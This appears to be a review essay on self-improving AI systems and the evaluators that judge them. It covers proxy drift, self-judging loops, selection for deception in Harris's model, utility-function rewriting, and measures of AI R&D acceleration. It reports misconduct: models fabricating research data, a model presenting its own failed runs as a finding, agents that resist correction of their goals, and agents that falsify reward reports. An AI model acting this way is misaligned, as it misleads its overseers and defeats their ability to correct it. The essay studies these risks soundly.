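These comparisons show that a search with a changing evaluator can do as well as one with a fixed evaluator, and sometimes better, but not that a system can do without an outside standard. The Red Queen machine replaces its evaluators, but people chose the anchor used to decide which evaluator wins. They also chose the rule about AI-written papers, the final tests and the judges who compared the results.

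A school could choose its examiners by how well they mark old essays whose correct marks it already knows. The examiners would change, but they would always be judged against the same marks. If those marks gave too little credit for originality, each new examiner might undervalue it more consistently than the last. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor, the equivalent of the marked essays, lets evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to the judgements it contains unless developers add further objectives.

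The experiments also don't show how much of the benefit comes from changing the evaluator and how much from ending up with a better one. Researchers could test this by rerunning the fixed-evaluator search with the Red Queen's final reviewer from the start. If the writer then did just as well, changing reviewers would matter only as a way to find a good one.

### An internal metric that stopped working

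A system can also revise its search when two of its measures disagree. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents retrain a 30-billion-parameter language model for a competition in solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different training methods. Another program compared their results and wrote the search plan for the next round. No one intervened after the start.

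The system had an internal test, which it could run itself, and the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

At first both scores rose together. In the third round, the agents greatly improved the model's results on the internal test's equation puzzles, which had looked like its main weakness. The internal score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score by only 0.01. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not.

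The next plan was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The final model scored 0.86, close to the best human entry's 0.87, and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system "changed what counted as evidence". The system did detect on its own that the internal test had become misleading, and it found a way to respond. But people had written a fixed set of rules, called a constitution, that made the leaderboard authoritative and required the system to watch for gaps between the leaderboard and internal scores. The system stopped relying on a proxy but kept the standard its developers had given it. Schaul's argument that an agent can't correct a faulty proxy from inside a closed system fits this case, since the correction depended on a score from outside.

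The evidence comes from one run, and the last step added only 0.01 to the leaderboard score. The system also used leaderboard scores to plan its search, so its final leaderboard score is not a fully independent check. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes another training system that revises its own measurements. When overall scores are no longer enough to diagnose a problem, it can add measurements during the run, such as how soon an agent makes its first edit.

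### When the rules change from outside

Sometimes an evaluator has to change because the world has changed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery business whose policies change. An agent that correctly refused a certain refund last month may be wrong to refuse it this month, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The company's system collects the agent's failures in real conversations, and a separate, more powerful model inspects them and proposes repairs. The agent then trains on the repaired decisions. Before each release, the new version takes a simulated test based on the latest policies. If the agent tells a customer it has issued a refund, the simulation checks whether the refund went through. The test doesn't change while the new version takes it, and a person has to approve the release.

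Over five updates, the rate of bad cases found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The commercial model that the agent was meant to replace had a rate of 4.60%. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below that model's to 1.7 points above it. The satisfaction figures are useful because the users did not help write the test.

Here the business decides what counts as good service, and the evaluator changes to match. Unlike a model that rewrites its own criteria, the agent can't raise its score by making the policy easier to follow.

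### Loops that judge themselves

A model can also act as its own evaluator. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small language models answer school mathematics questions, judge their own answers without an answer key, and train to produce more answers like the ones they accepted. A separate check against the correct answers was not used in training.

After two rounds, the share of the model's mathematics answers that its own judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%. Even if the judge accepted all 20 correct answers out of every 100, it must also have accepted about 74 of the 80 wrong ones.

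The size of this error depends on how often the model is right. If $a$ is the share of correct answers and $p$ is the share that the judge accepts, then

$$p - a \le 1 - a$$

because $p$ can't exceed 1. A model that is right 20% of the time can overstate its success by up to 80 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning at length. When they could reason, they got 76% to 88% of the answers right, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The main result is therefore an extreme case, but hard tasks are also where people most want a model to improve.

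Judges from other companies did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the wrong answers to three models from different families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. They still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before the second round of training. Training against all three judges at once also made the answers more convincing to a fourth judge. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed.

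The judge could solve 93% of the questions on its own, but when Zhou showed it a wrong answer and told it to recompute the solution, it accepted the wrong answer 72% of the time. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers. Training the model with rewards from a judge that solved each question without seeing the model's answer prevented the false gains, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same. A reliable evaluator can therefore keep persuasive wrong answers from counting as improvement without making the system more capable.

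This method works only when the judge can solve the task and an answer either matches or doesn't. In a programming experiment, a weak judge's verdicts got worse when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

Problems also arise in tasks with no single right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that model judges give too much credit for tidy structure and helpful comments. One judge rated a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it never released the memory it kept reserving and would eventually crash under heavy use. A loop that trained on such scores could produce neater programs that crashed just as often.

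### What an outside signal adds

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a general reason for these failures. If a model trains its successor only to reproduce its own outputs, perfect training yields a copy. If training is imperfect, the successor differs, but its similarity to the old model doesn't show whether it is better. If the same family of models also judges the result, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with one another more.

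Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without people from one that is closed to outside evidence. A scientific agent could run experiments and read the instruments by itself, and the measurements could still prove it wrong, so people don't have to supervise every step.

Nor does the outside evidence have to remain a large part of the training data. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, each successor combines a share $\alpha_t$ of outside data with the previous model's output. After $t$ steps, the fraction of the original error that remains is

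$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

If the shares of outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of the original. The error approaches zero even though the share of outside data does too. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the original error always remains. This calculation ignores the new errors that real training would introduce.

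Zhou's experiment qualifies the argument. A model judged answers reliably without outside feedback once it had to solve each question first, because it could already solve most of them. Its judgments could therefore help train a less accurate system, but they would be less useful for questions it couldn't solve. Zhou also needed the answer key to find out which way of judging worked.

Findings in the wider literature are similar. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and find that systems with stronger evaluators have improved more. They also cite evidence that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

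Some researchers are still trying to remove outside feedback from the loop. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), an agent and its method of evaluation develop together without access to benchmark scores. The researchers used the scores only afterwards, to measure the agent's performance, and compared the agent with a version of the Huxley machine that received scores throughout its search. The evidence that a loop has improved can therefore come from an outside standard even when the loop runs without one.

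## What each standard does to the problem of specifying objectives

An outside test can show that a system has improved, but only at whatever the test measures. Developers who choose the objective can choose badly, or choose well and fail to notice when circumstances change. If they instead let the environment select the agents, they can't specify the wrong objective, but the agents that persist may not be ones anybody wanted.

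The most familiar error is a proxy that diverges from what the developers wanted, as GenProg's tests did. The divergence may not appear at once. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research on learned reward models, programs trained to predict how good an output is. As researchers optimised a system harder for such a model's score, the true quality of its output rose, peaked and then fell. Suppose a company judges a help-desk program by how quickly it closes customers' requests. The program may at first answer customers faster, but later start closing requests without answering them.

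Scientific work offers a less clear-cut case. Chen and colleagues report a test in which seven leading models faced research tasks they could not honestly complete, so the only right response was to admit failure. The models failed this integrity test 34.2% of the time. When data were missing, all seven made some up, though some disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to finish made undisclosed fabrication much rarer, but the models still invented data, so the instructions were only part of the problem.

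### When the objective goes stale

A company can catch the help-desk program by asking a few customers whether anyone answered them. That check would not detect what Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, in which a system honestly and skilfully pursues an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. For example, a postal service's system might sort more letters per hour with fewer mistakes every year while customers switch to parcels.

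Other failures of self-improving systems show up in measurements the systems already record. For example, their outputs may become less varied or their practice tasks too similar. The letter sorter's records would show no such sign, because every number in them is improving. Noticing the problem requires information that the objective leaves out. The system in *A-Evolve-Training* detected that its internal test had stopped tracking the competition's leaderboard, but it had no way to judge whether a higher place on the leaderboard was worth pursuing.

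The evidence for frame lock-in is scattered. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, agents working on simulated physics reached the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. This looks more like an ordinary proxy failure than frame lock-in, with the correct answer standing in for understanding. Another study gives more direct evidence. It found that records of earlier failures helped agents make progress on open-ended research tasks, but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the previous approach. These studies show that frame lock-in can happen but don't establish how often it does.

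Researchers can already test whether a system judges proposed questions well. One benchmark had models judge the soundness of 1,099 research proposals, drawn from submissions to a machine-learning conference, and compared their judgements with the reviewers'. All twelve models tended to be too optimistic. According to Chen and colleagues, no benchmark tests whether a system notices that its own question has gone stale. They suggest giving systems stale objectives and measuring how much evidence the systems need before they object. They would also give credit to a system that dropped a line of work while its score was still rising, if later events showed that it was right to do so. This seems worth trying, but whoever wrote the benchmark would have to decide which objectives were stale.

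### Selfish machines and domesticated ones

If the letter sorter had to earn its electricity from customers, it would have to start sorting parcels or shut down, so its standard would change with its environment. But anything that kept the money coming in would help it survive, including making it hard for customers to leave.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection of this sort will make advanced AI selfish and power-seeking. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants inherit the traits responsible. AI systems meet all three because there are many of them and developers copy what works.

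In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. The conditions don't specify what does the selecting. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, often by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. This met the conditions, since the dogs varied, inherited their traits and left different numbers of descendants, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks's argument depends on blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides who reproduces.

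Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems have met this criterion so far. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models. AI systems now do much more of the design of their successors, but Boudry and Friederich think control over selection matters more than where the variations come from.

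AI development differs from blind evolution in other ways too. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so one system can draw on several lineages, and engineers can replace large parts of a system at once because they partly understand what a change will do. But domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

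Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI "goes feral", with systems copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could favour those that resist attempts to switch them off. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. This is only limited reassurance, because each system might plan its successors carefully while nobody planned which systems won the competition, much as every company has a strategy but no one decides which companies will exist in fifty years.

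A similar worry applies to companies that compete to sell AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand it less well. Plant breeders also worked without understanding genes, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. Boudry and Friederich expect this ignorance to make AI harder to control, but not to favour selfishness.

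The comparison with aviation works best for faults that people can see. An aircraft crash is obvious, but an AI system's false report may go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might understand what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness arose. Natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers effectively countering it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

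### When misleading the evaluators pays

Deception can spread without a selfish AI to begin it. Suppose that in Harris's model of self-designing AIs, the people who allocate computing power reward real ability but also, unintentionally, reward programs that mislead them. Harris writes the fitness of a program with ability $c$ and deception strategy $d$ as

$$f(c,d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)$$

where $f_C$ is what ability contributes and $f_D$ is what deception contributes. Under the two conditions of Harris's theorem on mean fitness, an upper limit and locked copies, the population's averages for both terms approach their highest reachable values. The population becomes as able as it can, and also as deceptive as pays.

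Selection can make deceptive programs outnumber honest ones even if the reward for deception is small and the programs have no desires. Suppose the best honest program has a fitness of 2, and an equally able program gains another 0.2 by misleading its evaluators. The deceptive type then grows 1.1 times as fast. If the two types start out equal in number and all offspring are the same type as their parents, there are about 2.6 deceptive programs for every honest one after ten generations, and about 117 after fifty.

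The result depends on how the evaluators behave. If they caught most deceivers and cut the deceivers' computing power, honesty would have the highest value of $f_D$, and the same theorem would predict an honest population. Harris also assumes that ability and deception evolve independently and can occur in any combination. That assumption might be false if the two traits competed for space, as copying and arithmetic did in the 32-byte programs that Cicala and colleagues studied. The evaluators in Harris's model never learn from experience, so the model does not fully answer Boudry and Friederich, who asked why designers would fail to respond.

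Let $\mu(f)$ be the average usefulness to people of programs with fitness $f$, and let $f^*$ be the highest reachable fitness. Harris also proves that if $\mu$ has no sudden jumps, then under the same conditions the population's expected usefulness approaches $\mu(f^*)$, which may be low. Suppose usefulness rises to 80 at a fitness of 1.8 and then falls to 50 at a fitness of 2, as it might with the learned reward models. If 2 is the highest reachable fitness, selection carries the population past the most useful point, and its expected usefulness approaches 50.

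Rare disasters are a further problem. If 99.999% of a million programs have nearly the highest fitness, ten do not, and a single one of those might cause a catastrophe. Harris represents this case by letting usefulness fall without limit as fitness approaches zero. Expected usefulness can then be disastrously low even though almost every program is very fit.

### Who picks the objective criteria

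Harris suggests that people could reduce the selection for deception by basing reproduction on objective criteria, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. An example is performance on a well-defined computing task, which a program can't improve by winning over a reviewer.

This should help with deception aimed at human evaluators. It helps less with other errors, as Harris acknowledges, because programs can still exploit flaws in an automatic test. GenProg's empty-list program did this.

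Somebody also has to pick the task, so the remedy moves human judgement from the individual programs to the design of the test. This helps because people can debate a test openly before there are any candidate programs to influence them. That protection weakens if earlier AI systems help to write the test.

Automatic scoring may lead people to choose what is easy to measure over what matters. Chen and colleagues cite a paper that lists this mistake, known as the McNamara fallacy, as a challenge for automated science. Automatic scoring could also make frame lock-in harder to notice. A manager who read the postal system's reports might remark that hardly anyone sends letters now, whereas a count of letters per hour would keep rising. Developers could use automatic tests to choose between programs and have people review the tests every few months. A program could then still gain by misleading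 the reviewers, but it would have fewer opportunities.

### Menezes's idle superintelligence

All of this assumes that a system keeps the objective it was given. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) argues that a sufficiently intelligent designed system will not keep it. Once the system can rewrite its utility function, it will choose one that anything satisfies, and then stop acting. Evolved systems avoid this because those that stop maintaining and copying themselves die out. Menezes concludes that intelligence can last only within an evolutionary process, which, if correct, would be a strong argument for the environment's standard.

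The example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three grid. The program has to slide the tiles into order, and its utility function is

$$u(S) = \begin{cases} 100 - n & \text{if the tiles are in order} \\ -n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the arrangement of the tiles and $n$ is the number of steps so far. From Menezes's starting position, the shortest solution takes two steps, so the highest possible utility is 98. Menezes then gives the program another option, which is to replace the function with one that always returns infinity. Since infinity is more than 98, the program takes this option and leaves the tiles where they are.

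Developers might try to lock the utility function, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence could, by definition, get around any lock people can devise. A better lock only raises the level of intelligence needed to break it, which Menezes calls the protection limit. Systems cleverer than people but below this limit still pursue their objectives, with the usual dangers. Better locks may therefore make matters worse by giving a system more time to start an evolutionary process, whose products would put their own persistence first.

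### Judging a rewrite by present goals

Rewriting the function beats solving the puzzle only if the program scores the result with the new function, which returns infinity. A new function that always returned 100 would also beat the 98 for solving the puzzle. If the program used its present function, as a Gödel machine does, rewriting would score −1, because the tiles would still be out of order and the rewrite counts as a step. Solving the puzzle would still score 98, so the program should solve it. In the same way, a parent would probably refuse a pill that made them perfectly happy to neglect their children.

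*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that both outcomes are possible, depending on how the agent calculates value. It describes three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent scores the whole future by its present function and takes into account that a rewrite will change its behaviour. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but assumes that no rewrite will change its behaviour.

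Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.6 per turn if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops. Suppose also that each turn counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady utility of 1 per turn adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
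|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove each of these results in general. The ignorant agent could accidentally damage itself, since it sees no difference between the options. The realistic agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but every later version will choose optimal actions according to the original utility function. Developers don't need to lock that function, because the agent has no reason to change it.

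Menezes's puzzle solver is a hedonistic agent, so the argument applies to that design, not to designed intelligence in general. Even a hedonistic agent might not fall idle. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and might then be hard to stop. Menezes expects such self-preservation from evolved systems.

However, the proof covers only changes to the utility function. The chess agent could instead alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. If the agent's goal is to receive reward, these reports satisfy its current goal, so it has no reason to avoid making the change. Menezes's conclusion could therefore still hold in another form, because agents might keep their goals but corrupt the evidence about whether they have met them. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each rewrite will do.

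Another drawback of a realistic agent is that it protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If its developers made a mistake in the original function, Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist correction. A letter sorter of this type would have a reason to stop its owners from switching it to parcels. Protecting the original goal prevents idleness, but it would also make frame lock-in harder to fix.

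Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. According to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and no longer wants to paint on the second. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies that she goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but gives up something she needs to get one.

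The critic seems right if wanting a blue wall means caring on the first day about how the wall ends up. An agent could be built to care only about whatever goal it has at each moment, but that would be a different kind of agent. In any case, the paper gives Menezes little support, since it argues that dropping a goal is permissible, not that a superintelligence will do it.

We also don't know whether real systems will have fixed goals to protect. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* objects that although an agent would defend a fixed goal once it had one, this doesn't explain how it came to have one. One suggested answer is that stable goals gradually replace unstable ones, because an agent that sticks to a goal has more influence over the future. If so, goals as well as agents would be selected for persistence, again without anyone choosing the result.

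### Specifying an improver

A realistic agent keeps its goal when it rewrites itself because it uses that goal to judge every rewrite. Developers can't rely on this with trained systems, which may not pursue what their training rewarded.

The gap matters more when one system builds another. Suppose a developer wants accurate translations. The developer could train a translator, train a system that builds translators, or train a system that builds the builders. Even in the last case, an instruction to produce accurate translations may not be enough. If the developer scores a builder by how its translators do on a test, the builder may learn to fill their training with texts that resemble the test. Rewarding builders this way leaves unspecified what the translators will do with a text unlike any on the test.

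Specifying a builder can still be easier than specifying the finished system, since a developer who couldn't write a translation program may be able to recognise a good translation. But the developer can't assume that each step will preserve the purpose.

An AI that built its own successor would face the same difficulty. Salib questions the usual assumption that it would want to build one. An AI that judged the future by its present goals would have a reason to hesitate, since its successor might not share them. But a system that had merely learned to improve code might, when asked, make machine-learning software more capable without considering what goals the result would pursue, even if the software was its own.

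## Whether AI is becoming more capable depends partly on the judge

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and someone has to judge whether the next ones are better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026. The models roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work.

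### How the index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns results from many benchmarks into one number per model. A plain average would mislead, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The method, which Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), instead gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and assumes that

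$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores at once.

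People choose which benchmarks to include, though nobody sets the weights by hand, and models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier comparison in which GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

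A model's score can also change when the model doesn't. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra stayed ahead, and the scores had changed only slightly, probably because new results had changed the estimates. Legg and Hutter objected to IQ-style scores for machines for a similar reason.

### How Epoch graded its own work

In the October round of the comparison, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores the work by the share of requirements it meets, using the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the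 task over to the model.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in October. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but neither did a single task to the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The comparison therefore has three possible results:

| Standard | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index of benchmarks | 174 | About the same |
| Average share of requirements met | 82% | 65% |
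| Tasks done to the employee standard | 0 | 0 |

A manager who wants to hand over whole tasks would call this a draw. One who plans to have a person finish the work would probably prefer Fable 5.2. The difference may also be partly luck, because in a set of 11 tasks, a model could gain 18 points by meeting every requirement on two tasks where its rival met none.

An average of 65% doesn't mean a model has done 65% of the job, because it may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone would have had to notice this mistake before using any of the rest of the work.

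The test also gets harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The average score could therefore stay level for a year while AI took over more of Epoch's work.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a third benchmark, their set of 206 tasks, even though they consider it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and left out government and real estate. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other benchmarks do. An official who wants help with planning applications might reasonably disagree with their choice of fields.

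### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects that people had paid for. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

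When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%, equivalent to 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% (99 projects) when it announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The Center improved the scaffolding, the software through which a model uses files and tools, when it tested the newer models, so some of the early rise may have come from that. A client who only wants the finished work has no reason to care whether the model or the scaffolding improved.

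The size of the latest improvement depends heavily on the test. Fable 5.2's rate is about double the 21% that Anthropic reports for its own Claude Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that other benchmarks show only minimal gains over Opus 5.5, which still leads on two tests where a judge rates finished work. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks and expects most everyday users to notice little difference.

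### Is a client's acceptance a standard set by the environment?

Clients are part of a freelancer's environment, and freelancers nobody hires have to find other work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects from the freelance market but doesn't reproduce this selection, since no client chose the AI over a person, paid it or came back with a second project. Evaluators stand in for the clients, and they may judge differently. A real client might accept a slightly worse logo at a hundredth of the price, or reject an equally good one because checking it takes too long.

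The index's standard also stays fixed, while a market's would not. If an AI could produce acceptable logos for a few cents, logos would get cheaper, other sellers would use the same AI, and clients might start asking for something it couldn't produce. The AI's success would then change what counts as success, just as repeated wins with paper in rock-paper-scissors would lead opponents to play scissors. The fixed projects allow a comparison between a model from 2025 and one from 2026, but they can't show how either would do in the market that the newer model helps to create.

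Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* described a gap of this kind. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, but AI's effects on the economy remained small. The test may leave out something important about real jobs, or employers may be slow to change how they work. In the second case, a judgment based on economic effects would reflect the employers as well as the models.

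Even a real client's acceptance would be a standard that someone set, because clients write their own purposes into their instructions, much as developers do. In the environment, though, many clients with different purposes judge the work, and no one person controls the overall result.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae reported from the company's securities filing that the share was over 90% in September. Between April and June, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the following three months, the figure was more than 45 times, according to the filing.

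These figures measure code, which is a proxy for research progress. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that Claude increased their output about fourfold, half the eightfold rise in code. Human review of the code had also become a bottleneck.

A discussion started by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, explains why code can grow much faster than research. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding and half on other work, and every result needs the same amount of each. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the other work, so results and code could at most double too. An eightfold rise in code therefore means people now write more code for each result. Some of the extra code may be valuable, for example if it tests ideas that nobody had time for before. However, one participant reports testing more product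 ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's part in research directly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, along with the company's oversight of AI agents and its use of computing power. It found that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

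The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises.

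The same ratings give very different impressions depending on which level of AI involvement one counts. Claude performed none of the measured work with full autonomy, led 26% of it, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. A small increase in Claude's contribution can also move a task from "collaboration" to "led by AI", so the share that AI leads can rise quickly even if Claude's contribution to each task grows slowly.

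The measurement is weaker because the rater comes from the same model family as the worker. Hong found that the models in Epoch's comparison preferred their own output to better human work, and Claude may likewise overrate its own part in a project. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias would inflate both figures and could not easily explain the rise between them, though the 26% figure could still be too high. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

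### An outside estimate of the pace

In one outside assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it applies to well-specified tasks. METR also would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

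METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures ranging from 1.1, a slight acceleration, to 2.9, a large one.

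METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check this well because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up.

Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, have also differed over a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

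### An audit of recursive self-improvement

Faster progress at a company that uses AI does not by itself prove recursive self-improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined the evidence researchers give when they claim it. They searched for papers by a fixed rule in October 2026, read the full text of 114 eligible studies, and recorded what each claimed and how it tested the claim. In 90 of the studies, the researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving.

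The audit separates claims about the final product from claims about the process that made it. A higher test score supports the claim that a system is better than its first version. To show that a method works reliably, researchers have to repeat the whole process, since one run may have been lucky. To show that the process itself has improved, they need a comparison with the same starting point and budget, which Yang and Xu also require. The audit calls this a swap test.

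Suppose an early procedure raises a system's score from 40 to 50, and a later procedure raises the resulting system's score from 50 to 65. The larger gain doesn't show that the later procedure is better, because the early one might also have raised the score from 50 to 65. A swap test would check this by running the early procedure on the system that scored 50.

Among the 90 studies:

| Evidence reported | Share or number of studies |
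|---|---|
| Some test of the product beyond the tasks used in development | 90% |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 60% |
| Tested results from two or more runs of the whole process | 22% |
| Claim of a better improvement procedure | 26 studies |
| Same-start, same-budget comparison of earlier and later procedures, among those 26 | 4 studies |

Most of the 26 studies made some comparison, and it usually favoured the new procedure. But these comparisons couldn't show whether the improvement came from a better procedure, a better starting point or a larger budget. Iacob and colleagues ran each coding search with the Red Queen Gödel Machine only once, so it is also unclear whether those results would repeat.

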